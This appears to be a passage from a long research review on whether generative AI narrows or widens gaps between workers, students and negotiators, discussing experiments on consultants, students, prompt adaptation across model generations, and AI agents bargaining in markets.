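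Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group two kinds of work. One was a series of 18 tasks about developing and marketing a product, which GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 did these tasks faster and better than those without it. The half who had performed worse beforehand improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the top half.

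The researchers designed the other task so that GPT-4 would fail at it. Consultants had to compare a spreadsheet with interviews to reach the right answer about a business. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI got it right. The rates were 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, one of which had also received a short introduction to prompting.

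Average performance fell, but the gap between strong and weak consultants did not necessarily widen. If GPT-4's wrong answer misled both groups equally, the gap would have stayed the same. The experiment does show that even highly trained people may not notice when a task is beyond a model's abilities, and that a tool that helps them on other tasks can then make their work worse.

### Who selects and verifies

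*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile these results. It defines "judgement burden" as the expertise and effort a person needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. The burden is light when the output is reliable or someone else has already checked it, so weaker performers gain expertise they lacked. If quality varies and users have to check the output themselves, the burden is heaviest for those who know least about the subject. Stronger performers then gain more, and weaker ones may act on bad advice.

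Dang and Nguyen tested part of this explanation on a first-year economics course at a British business school. The course was half microeconomics and half macroeconomics, each worth 50 marks in the same final exam. In 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides with quizzes, but only for macroeconomics. A teaching assistant the students knew checked everything before release. Students in the previous year had no such materials for either half.

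There were 85 students in each year. Dang and Nguyen compared the change in the average macroeconomics mark with the change in the average microeconomics mark, a method called difference-in-differences:

*effect* = (34.85 − 34.12) − (34.26 − 35.87) = 0.73 + 1.61 = 2.34 marks

Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a fall in microeconomics marks that did not occur in macroeconomics. About three-quarters of it came from the bottom fifth of students. The share scoring below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class result, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in macroeconomics and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in microeconomics, a difference of 24.7 percentage points between the two changes. The estimate for the share below 30 held up when Dang and Nguyen removed the lowest-scoring students of the earlier year, but the estimate for the average mark became much less certain.

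Students revised for both halves at the same time, so the new materials may have drawn them away from microeconomics. This would raise one mark and lower the other without anyone learning more overall. Dang and Nguyen point out that students' marks in the two halves became more closely correlated, whereas they would expect a weaker correlation if students had moved their time from one half to the other. But the increase was not statistically significant.

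No students received the same materials unchecked, which is the bigger problem for their explanation. Extra quizzes may help struggling students whether or not anyone has checked the quizzes, so the experiment can't show that the checking made a difference. It also doesn't test AI skill, because the students never prompted the model.

The experiment suggests that checking on other people's behalf can take little time. The teaching assistant spent about two and a half hours over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes per student, and would have needed no longer for a class of 300. These figures are one person's estimates for one course. If they are typical, an organisation can use a little staff time to remove much of the advantage that its best checkers would otherwise have over their colleagues.

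The explanation fits the other studies unevenly:

| Who used AI | What they had to judge | Change in the gap | Fit with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software support agents | Whether to send replies modelled on those of the best agents | Narrower | Good. The assistant also stayed silent on topics with too little training data |
| Alibaba support agents | Whether to send a suggested diagnosis or solution | Narrower | Partial. It doesn't explain why the best agents got worse |
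| Argentine adults | What to ask and what to accept | Narrower | Good only if the answers were reliable |
| Kenyan business owners | Which suggestions to act on | Wider | Good, but Dang and Nguyen drew on this study to form the explanation |
| Student debaters | Which arguments and evidence to use | Wider | Good, though with few scholarship holders |
| Consultants on the task GPT-4 failed | Whether to trust a wrong answer | Unclear, as the average fell | Can't tell |

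The Argentine experiment fits this pattern least well. Participants decided what to ask and which answers to use, as the Kenyan owners did, but the gap between them shrank by three-quarters. This is probably because the documents contained everything they needed, so GPT-4.1 could give a good answer to almost any sensible request. Participants could also get strong results with little effort by relying heavily on the assistant. The reliability of the output therefore seems to matter more than who selects it, though selection becomes important when some of the output is bad.

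Dang and Nguyen cite one experiment that varied the design of the tool. Secondary-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later exam without it. A tutoring version with safeguards largely avoided this harm. This is good evidence that design can change the outcome, but it concerns average learning rather than the gap between students.

### How better AI can reverse the direction

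Benzell and Myers, in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), offer a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be fooled by bad output. They assume that a job combines several tasks and that AI may be able to do only some of them. At first, only people who are worse than the AI at those tasks use it, so they catch up. Once the AI is better than everyone at those tasks, stronger workers use it too, and the remaining differences come from the tasks it can't do.

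In an invented example based on a simple version of this idea, an analyst's output is their score for gathering evidence multiplied by their score for drawing conclusions, and AI can only gather evidence. The weaker analyst scores 2 for gathering and 4 for conclusions, and the stronger one scores 6 and 5. Each uses the AI whenever it gathers evidence better than they do.

| AI's score for gathering | Weaker analyst's output | Stronger analyst's output | Ratio | Absolute gap |
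|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 30 | 3.75 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 1.88 | 14 |
| 6 | 24 | 30 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 12 | 48 | 60 | 1.25 | 12 |
| 24 | 96 | 120 | 1.25 | 24 |

The absolute gap falls from 22 to 6, then rises to 24 as the AI improves. An experiment run when the AI scored 4 or 6 would find a narrower gap, but that result would be a poor guide to what happened next. If poor conclusions limited output more severely than in this example, the ratio would start to rise again too. The gap would close only if AI also overtook both analysts at drawing conclusions. Differences in AI skill could sustain performance gaps in the same way for as long as people still have to set the goal and check the result.

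### Ratios, absolute gaps and income

Between the first and last rows of the table, the ratio of the two analysts' output falls from 3.75 to 1.25, while the absolute gap grows from 22 to 24. If each unit of output earns $1,000, the stronger analyst earns $22,000 more than the weaker one before AI and $24,000 more with the best AI. However, the stronger analyst's share of their combined income falls from 79% to 56%, because shares depend on the ratio.

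The absolute gap is therefore the right measure of who earns more and by how much. Power concentration is about shares, so the ratio matters more there, and in this example the two analysts become more equal by that measure. The example also assumes that the price stays the same even though the analysts together produce more than five times as much. If the price fell to $250 per unit, the income gap would shrink to $6,000. Where the superstar effect applies, neither the gap nor the ratio in output is a good guide to income.

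The absolute gap between workers can grow even when the weaker worker has the larger percentage gain. If one worker goes from 10 to 14 units and another from 40 to 48, the first improves by 40% and the second by only 20%, but the gap between them grows from 30 units to 34. The main levelling results also hold in absolute terms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the weakest agents gained 0.5 resolutions per hour while the strongest gained almost nothing, so both the ratio and the absolute gap shrank. Cruces and colleagues measured the absolute gap directly. Among the consultants, gains of 43% and 17% would have widened the absolute gap only if the stronger group's original scores were more than two and a half times the weaker group's.

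These experiments also limit how far a strong performer can get ahead. A support agent can answer only the customers in the queue, a rating can't go above five, and a report can't earn more than full marks. No participant could use AI to serve a million customers. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about gaps among people doing the same job, but little about whether a few people could pull far ahead of everyone else.

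### Prior ability and AI skill

AI can narrow the gap between people who differ in prior ability while opening a gap between people who differ in AI skill. Suppose two experts each score 80 on a task without AI and two novices each score 40. One expert and one novice are good at using AI. With AI, the expert who uses it well scores 100 and the other expert still scores 80, while the novice who uses it well scores 90 and the other novice scores 60.

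The average gap between experts and novices falls from 40 points to 15, while the average gap between skilled and unskilled AI users rises from zero to 25. A researcher who recorded only expertise would report a levelling effect and miss the new gap. Studies therefore need to measure both expertise and skill with AI, as Anand and Idan tried to do with their students.

Otis and colleagues found no evidence that the AI adviser's effect differed between Kenyan business owners who had used ChatGPT before and those who hadn't. But 80% of the owners had never used any generative AI, and having tried ChatGPT is a weak sign of skill with AI.

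Skill with AI also seems to include judging how much to rely on a particular tool for a particular task. Software support agents who followed the assistant's suggestions most closely in their first month gained nearly 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. The agents who followed more suggestions may have differed in other ways, but accepting most suggestions was apparently a good policy. In Kenya, however, owners who acted on generic suggestions often hurt their businesses. A person who learned to trust or doubt one tool's output could therefore do badly with another.

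### Predicting the direction in a new setting

The following checks help to predict whether AI will narrow or widen a gap:

- **Try the AI alone.** Give it a sample of the real work and compare the results with what weaker workers produce without help. If the AI is clearly better and seldom wrong, expect levelling.
- **Find out who catches mistakes.** Levelling is more likely if a colleague or the tool's designer has already removed bad output. If each user has to spot it, people who know the subject will probably gain more, and others may end up worse off.
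- **List what the AI can't do.** If the result depends heavily on those parts of the job, a gap that narrows now may widen as the AI improves.
- **See who uses the tool, and how.** Heavy use by weaker workers strengthens levelling. Strong workers may lose if the tool interrupts a routine that already works.
- **Look for a ceiling.** A fixed number of customers or a maximum mark can hide how much the best users would gain if they were free to take on more work.
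- **Record more than one gap.** Measure AI skill separately from earlier performance, and report units or dollars as well as percentages. Compare weak performers who have AI with equally weak performers who don't, so that regression to the mean doesn't look like levelling.

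## Whether the advantage lasts as models improve

If a new model makes someone's skill with AI tools unnecessary after a year, that person has little time to build wealth from it. One prediction is that the skill will lose value as models get better at inferring what users want, asking clarifying questions and checking their own work. The opposite prediction is that skill will continue to matter because each new model will make harder tasks possible, and those tasks will again require skill to do well.

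### Why skill may fade in value

AI companies have been deleting instructions that their older models needed. Claude Code's system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user request. Anthropic writes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of this prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Experienced users had learned to give strict rules, add examples and repeat important points. Anthropic now advises against all three, because newer models have better judgement and examples can narrow what they try.

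Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the newer model's output worse. An expert who reuses old prompts could therefore do worse than a newcomer who simply describes the problem.

Newer models may also do some of the work that used to set skilled users apart. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps in a request from context, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and tests code thoroughly before it treats a task as finished. But this is OpenAI's description of its own product, and it doesn't compare skilled users with unskilled ones.

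### Why harder tasks may restore its value

Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* likens AI to a lever that keeps getting longer. A good instruction improves more work as agents become able to work alone for days rather than minutes. The article expected agents to handle a week of human work by 2028, and Anthropic already describes Claude Fable 5 as effective on work that takes a person days or weeks.

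Anthropic also writes that the teams with the best results give Fable 5 their hardest unsolved problems, and that people who test it only on simple work tend to underestimate it. If so, choosing ambitious tasks is part of the skill. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that good prompts, context and saved workflows still matter, and that the model performs even better with them.

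There is some evidence that people do move on to new kinds of work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the month they started using Claude Code, they worked in 2.5 more programming languages than expected, compared with an earlier average of 0.9 a month. About two-thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu left out all the code Claude had helped write. However, someone who has just decided to work in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install Claude Code, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase.

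Quispe and Xu's model assumes that delegated work is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify and verify it, which would keep skill valuable if true. But in their data, developers who had previously used few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists, so the agent also helped specialists catch up in breadth.

### A worked example with two generations of models

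Both predictions can be right about different tasks. In this invented example, a skilled and an unskilled user attempt a routine report and a month-long software project, first with an older model and then with a newer one. Skill adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success in every case.

| Task | Model | Unskilled user | Skilled user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | Older | 38% | 73% | 35 points |
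| Routine report | Newer | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| Software project | Older | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Software project | Newer | 38% | 73% | 35 points |

Although skill contributes the same amount throughout, the gap between more and less skilled users almost disappears on the report and widens on the project. This is because skill matters most on tasks that could either succeed or fail, and makes little difference when success or failure is nearly certain. A researcher who gives every new model the same test will therefore see the gap close even if skill matters as much as ever.

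Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning people of known AI skill to an older or a newer model and comparing them on tasks that average users of each model complete about half the time. Skill's contribution to the log-odds of success should shrink if skill is losing value, and stay near 1.5 if harder tasks restore that value. If the contribution fell to 0.5 on the newer model, for example, the skilled user would complete 50% of the software projects and the gap would be only 12 points.

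Such a study would also have to measure domain expertise, since harder tasks may simply require more of it. It should also record whether the same people do best each time, because someone who writes excellent short prompts may be poor at directing an agent for a week. If the gap reopens with different people ahead, results would stay unequal, but no particular group would grow steadily richer.

### An early test of prompt adaptation

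*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of a better model from the effect of users adapting their prompts to it. The experiment, run in December 2023, asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. It randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. Each person wrote at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

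People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.19 standard deviations. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that improvement, which must have come from the model because the prompts were the same. The rest came from the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, which were 24% longer. Those prompts gave no significant benefit when run through DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only once a model could follow it.

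Users' adaptation therefore accounted for about half the gain, but that doesn't mean adaptation made people more unequal. Participants at all performance levels adapted by similar amounts, through trial and error in a session of about 20 minutes, and the weakest gained the most overall. Jahani and colleagues label their performance scale deciles, but their coefficients match the average gain only if the scale runs to 100. On that reading, the weakest participants gained about twice as much as the strongest.

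The researchers had predicted this narrowing with a simple model of the quality of a result:

*Q* = 1 − e^(−*θsx*)

Here *θ* is the capability of the AI model, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort the user puts into prompts. If each unit of effort costs *k*, users stop when more effort is no longer worthwhile, and quality reaches

*Q* = 1 − *k* / (*θs*)

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and *θ* is 0.5. A user with a skill of 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.6, and one with a skill of 1 reaches 0.8. If *θ* doubles to 1, they reach 0.8 and 0.9, so the gap halves. The model shows why skill matters less as *θ* rises when the task stays the same and quality can't exceed 1, as with the routine report in the table. It leaves out harder tasks, which might make skill more valuable again.

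### Tests on newer models

Later tests of particular prompting techniques mostly suggest that the advantage fades as models improve. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave models school mathematics problems with either a simple request to think step by step or an elaborate set of rules, one of which forbade outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the rules and 93 with the simple request. GPT-5 did worse with the rules, partly because it took them too literally, solving 94.0% of 1,317 problems with them and 96.4% without them. GPT-4o's gain amounts to only four problems, so it is less well established than GPT-5's loss.

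*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three families of models on 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model less than its predecessor, and some made its results worse. Qwen models kept benefiting from worked examples, and results for Mistral models were mixed. The newest GPT model tested was GPT-4o, so the study is weak evidence about current systems, but it does suggest that users need to retest their techniques whenever they change models.

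Agents are harder to test in this way, because what a user writes next depends on what the agent has just done. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds a simulated user from a person's recorded coding session and replays part of the session with other agents. Sixteen people compared replays of their own sessions without knowing which agent was which, and 12 learned that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough. Most of these sessions, then, were well below the limit of what the best models could do. Researchers could use the same method to give one agent simulated users with different levels of skill.

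Instructions that supply local knowledge have lasted better than generic ones. Microsoft (2026) advises developers to replace generic advice such as "handle errors appropriately", which is redundant for a leading model, with the local standard. Anthropic similarly recommends saving knowledge specific to a person, team or product. Such knowledge is mostly domain expertise, so people who know their work well may keep an advantage long after clever phrasing stops helping.

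### What makes a lead grow or shrink

Whether a lead in earnings lasts depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast others catch up:

*lead next year* = *lead this year* × (1 + *growth* − *erosion*)

A lead of $10,000 a year grows to about $16,000 after five years if annual growth is 30% and annual erosion is 20%. With 20% growth and 30% erosion, it falls to about $5,900.

A lead in skill could grow through practice, though probably only modestly, since long-standing Claude users have only a small advantage and Jahani's participants adapted quickly. Reinvested earnings could matter more. People who earn more through their skill can buy more and better agents, or shares in a business, which turns their lead in skill into a lead in access or ownership.

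Reusable workflows could also help a lead grow. Developers often save instructions for agents in files called "skills" so that they don't have to explain their methods each time. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) had AI write such files from 13 developers' past sessions, then tested the files by replaying other sessions with simulated users. An AI judge scored the results out of 100.

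| Instructions given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| File based on the developer's own sessions | 67.6 |
| File based on another developer's sessions | 67.8 |
| File based on everyone's sessions | 68.4 |

Only the shared file did significantly better than no file. It did just as well when Huang and colleagues left out the sessions of the developer they were testing it on, so a newcomer could have benefited as much. But on repetitive work, where a developer had at least six related past sessions, the personal file beat no file by 10 points and the shared file by nearly 6. This result covers only 12 tasks, but it suggests that a private library of workflows is most useful to people who do the same kind of work repeatedly.

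These libraries also need upkeep. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), coding agents took the required action more often with revised instruction files than with old ones, even when every command in the old file still worked. The need for upkeep can favour people who keep learning, but a company can also maintain one good file for all its staff.

Shared templates can replace other parts of the skill, as the topic roadmap may have done for Anand and Idan's novices. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with prompts improved by a checklist and with having the model ask clarifying questions first. Both methods improved on ordinary prompts, but the checklist did so more consistently, and the questions usually took extra time. A checklist is also easy to share. Anthropic and OpenAI publish recommended wording for their models, and Claude Code has a command that trims a user's outdated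 instructions.

### Training and how long it lasts

Training spreads skill, but it doesn't always make results more equal. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a little information about where to apply AI seems to have widened the gap between the top firms and the rest. This doesn't show that firms that were already ahead gained most, because a firm could have started in the middle and ended at the top.

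Nielsen writes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the startups were in a three-month programme. Three months is long enough to affect early sales, but a lead would have to last for years to build a fortune.

How people use AI while they learn may also affect how much they retain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then tested them all without it. Students who had used AI scored higher on the immediate test and kept a smaller gain a week later. The gain lasted among those who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Those who used it as a tutor may already have been keener to learn, so the difference might not be entirely due to how they used AI.

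### AI that directs other AI

The strongest reason to expect the advantage from skill to fade is that AI can increasingly direct other AI, including by dividing up work and checking output, which were both part of the human user's skill. Claude Fable 5 can split work among subagents (agents that work under another agent) and revise its own instruction files as it learns from a task. Anthropic also says that separate subagents with a fresh view of the work tend to check it better than a model criticising itself.

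AI can also improve instructions through trial and error. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) describes a method that turns a plain request into an instruction file, then improves the file by observing how a model performs with it. The method raised average scores by 22% to 29% for most of the models tested. On a reading test, a ready-made file cut one small model's score from 0.207 to 0.048, while the file from Prompt2Skill raised it to 0.492. If this kind of tuning becomes routine, users will gain little from learning each model's quirks.

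But an AI that writes instructions still needs information about what the user wants. In the image experiment, GPT-4's rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, often because it added details or changed the user's meaning. GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models and couldn't ask the user questions. Current models can, but the user still has to know the answers and recognise a bad result.

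For now, models also need some guidance on how to direct other models. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less often than a user would like, and provides a sentence that anyone can copy to tell it to delegate more. Deciding which project to assign a hundred agents to is a harder skill to copy, but it depends at least as much on knowing a business or field as on knowing AI.

### Whether users can still check the work

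Delegating work to an agent can weaken the understanding people need to check that work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and added features to it without the agent.

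Students with the agent finished the website faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood the result less well:

| Question about the student's own code | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions and other named parts does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

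Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so students with the agent could barely recognise their own code. They predicted the effect of a change about as well as the other students, though Balepur and colleagues suggest those questions may have been too easy.

When students had to add features without the agent, the two groups did not differ significantly. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent group gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. These estimates depend on a statistical model because the experiment did not randomise understanding, but they help explain how a large gain in output could disappear without the agent.

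Prior coding ability did not predict how well students with the agent did on the first task, but it predicted how well they understood the result. An employer who looked only at the finished websites would have seen the gap between stronger and weaker coders narrow, and missed a difference in understanding that could matter when something went wrong. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file also understood more than those who let changes through automatically, but only seven students did this, and they tended to know more about coding beforehand.

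The experiment measured understanding rather than the ability to find errors, and it used GPT-4.1, a much weaker model than current agents. Other evidence on whether AI use harms learning is mixed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, and Balepur and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can harm the learning of new skills. Cruces and colleagues asked follow-up questions and found no harm, but they asked them immediately afterwards and about the same business problem.

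If the loss of understanding builds up over years, people who learned their field before they began to delegate could gain a lasting advantage, because they would be among the few who could tell when an agent had gone wrong. They could lose that advantage if they, too, began to delegate everything. How much it is worth depends on whether AI becomes better than people at finding its own mistakes, including cases where the agent did what the user asked but the request was wrong.

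## Negotiation and investing: separating the user's skill from the model's quality

Writing a better report with AI doesn't make anyone else's report worse, but in bargaining over a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss. If a seller would accept any price above $18,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $22,000, a deal creates $4,000 of value, and the price determines how much each side gets. Any extra money a better agent wins for one side comes from the other, though both sides consent to the deal, unlike in fraud.

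In such a contest, the outcome depends only on the difference between the two sides. If both agents improve equally, neither user gains, which may be why ChatGPT didn't seem to help student debaters whose opponents had it too. But a small advantage could still help even after models become excellent negotiators, because a contest has no maximum score that everyone can reach.

### Holding the model or the instructions fixed

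A user who gets a good price through an agent may have written good instructions or may have had a better model. Researchers can separate the two effects by varying either the instructions or the model while keeping the other fixed and using the same opponents. In this invented example, buyers' agents bargain with the same sellers over $4,000, and the table shows how much each kind of agent wins on average.

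| Buyer's instructions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1,600 | $2,100 |
| Skilled | $2,000 | $2,300 |

Skilled instructions are worth $400 with the weaker model but only $200 with the stronger one, so a better model partly replaces skill. If the last figure were $2,700, skilled instructions would be worth $600 with the stronger model, and people with both advantages would pull further ahead. To test whether better models make skill more or less valuable, an experiment has to vary both the instructions and the model. Varying only one can show that it matters, but not how its effect depends on the other.

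### One model, many authors

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra held the model fixed while participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal therefore gave them $4,000 to divide.

Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer agent and a seller agent, after seeing examples of good and bad ones. They could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was one dollar for every $1,000 their agents won, averaged over the two roles. A participant earned $2 if their agents always took half the surplus, and $3 if the agents took three-quarters.

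Everyone had the same goal, so a low price could not reflect a seller's kindness or need for quick cash, as it might in an ordinary market. Differences in results had to come from the instructions or from chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Imas, Lee and Misra separated these by matching each agent with many counterparts. A simplified version of the calculation is:

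*buyer's share* = *average* + *b* + *s* + *remainder*

Here *b* is the effect of whoever wrote the buyer's instructions, and *s* the effect of whoever wrote the seller's. An agent that does well against hundreds of opponents has a high *b* as a buyer or a low *s* as a seller, whereas a good result against one opponent could be luck.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated customers, reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 took part in a comparison group that negotiated without agents. About 73% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus came from who had written the instructions. The other 27% includes chance and any tendency for two particular agents to bargain unusually well or badly together.

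According to Imas's lecture slides, participants' personal characteristics, such as demographics and personality, explained 16.9% of the variation. Embeddings of the instructions, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning, explained 63%. The agents never saw the participants' characteristics, so any effect of personality had to pass through what people wrote. The 63% figure may be too high, because a long list of numbers can fit chance patterns as well as real ones.

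eLLMo treats everything that personal characteristics leave unexplained, about 83%, as machine fluency. That is too much. If the shares refer to the same total, 27% did not come from the authors at all, which leaves at most 56% for unmeasured differences between them. Some of that 56% may be luck in wording, because each person submitted only one set of instructions per role. A better test of lasting skill would ask the same people to write instructions for a new negotiation and check whether the same ones came out ahead.

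Part of the skill is anticipating how an agent will fill gaps in its instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra compare a prompt to an incomplete contract, since no author can foresee every situation. They call the resulting danger "specification hazard". For example, an agent told to get the best deal possible might settle quickly to avoid conflict, and its user might never learn that a better price was available.

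Results varied somewhat more between agents than between people bargaining for themselves. According to eLLMo, the variance was 16.5% higher, which makes the standard deviation only about 8% higher. The share of deals that split the surplus equally fell from about 35% with people to 14% with agents. A person may feel awkward about demanding more than half, and an agent lacks that restraint if its instructions don't mention it.

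Delegation also changed who did well. Among people who sold for themselves, women got worse results than men, but the AI agents that sold for women did better than those that sold for men. AI can therefore put different people ahead without widening the overall gap much, and a skilled human negotiator may not gain the most from having an agent.

The slides report "not much of a difference" with better models. If both sides received the better model, we would expect little change in the average result, since the two shares must still add up to $4,000 in every deal. Such a test can show that instructions still matter when everyone upgrades, but not what one person gains by having a better model than the other side.

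### Same interview, different models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such a mismatch with real goods. Anthropic recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

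Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

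| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | As a share of the mean price |
|---|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 13% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 12% |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Not applicable |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant | Not applicable |

Together, the two price effects imply that an item would sell for about $5.13 more with Opus selling to Haiku than with Haiku selling to Opus, or 26% of the mean price of $20.05. Taken separately, the effects are 22% and 20% of the median price of $12, but those percentages may overstate the effect on a typical item if a few expensive ones produced much of the dollar gap. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

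Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals. Choosing whom to bargain with is part of an agent's value to the user, but a difference in that skill would make the estimates a less exact measure of haggling.

Users with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. This is a weak test, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to reach the usual significance threshold. People may also have cared more about which objects they got than about a few dollars.

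Some participants had asked for hard bargaining, while others wanted their colleagues to think they were nice. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Anthropic concluded that model quality mattered much more than these instructions in this experiment, and acknowledged some tension with the findings of Imas, Lee and Misra.

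### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Project Deal provides only weak evidence that instructions don't matter. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, with a *p*-value of 0.778. Those figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so the experiment could easily have missed savings from aggressive instructions as large as those from Opus. Anthropic also didn't assign the aggressive instructions at random, so people who asked for them may have differed in other ways.

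Adjusting for asking prices may have removed part of the effect of user skill. The adjustment was right if aggressive sellers owned better things, but if they asked more for similar things, choosing a high price was itself an instruction and may have earned them money.

How aggressively users tell an AI to negotiate is also a poor measure of their machine fluency. "Negotiate hard" sets a tone but doesn't specify what to offer first, when to concede or when to walk away. Participants in the car experiment wrote their own plans for these decisions and could revise them after practice runs. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in a similar way to learn what they wanted, which probably made their instructions more alike, particularly since they all worked at an AI company.

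The participants also had different incentives. The car experiment paid people only for the surplus they won, whereas Anthropic's employees were trading with colleagues and could reasonably accept a lower price to stay on good terms. The two models Anthropic compared, its leading one and its smallest, also differed widely.

The results are therefore compatible. Instructions can matter a great deal when people write their own and everyone has the same model, but much less when a standard interview produces them. If so, a short interview can spread much of the skill, and the shared checklist and topic roadmap described earlier may do the same. The remaining advantage comes from the model, so it depends on access.

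### What a better model is worth

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also varied the model, but gave all the agents in each role the same basic instructions. Nine models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property, each as both buyer and seller. When GPT-3.5, a weak model, was the seller, the choice of buyer's model changed the discount from the retail price by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller's model changed the discount by up to 14.9 points.

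If this pattern holds in real markets, shoppers can't protect themselves much by getting a better agent, while businesses gain a lot from one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that a weaker agent makes buyers pay about 2% more and costs sellers up to 14% of their profit. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on price and the second on profit. On a $20,000 car that would earn the dealer $2,000, paying 2% more costs the buyer $400, while losing 14% of the profit costs the dealer $280.

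In the same experiment, buyer agents with large budgets gave in more readily, even though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. Those with smaller budgets got larger discounts on the same products. A skilled user could exploit this by giving the agent a budget below their true limit, at the risk of missing a deal.

But a more powerful model doesn't always win the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents representing a supplier and a business customer. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model was the worst seller against other companies' leading models, keeping only 27% of the surplus.

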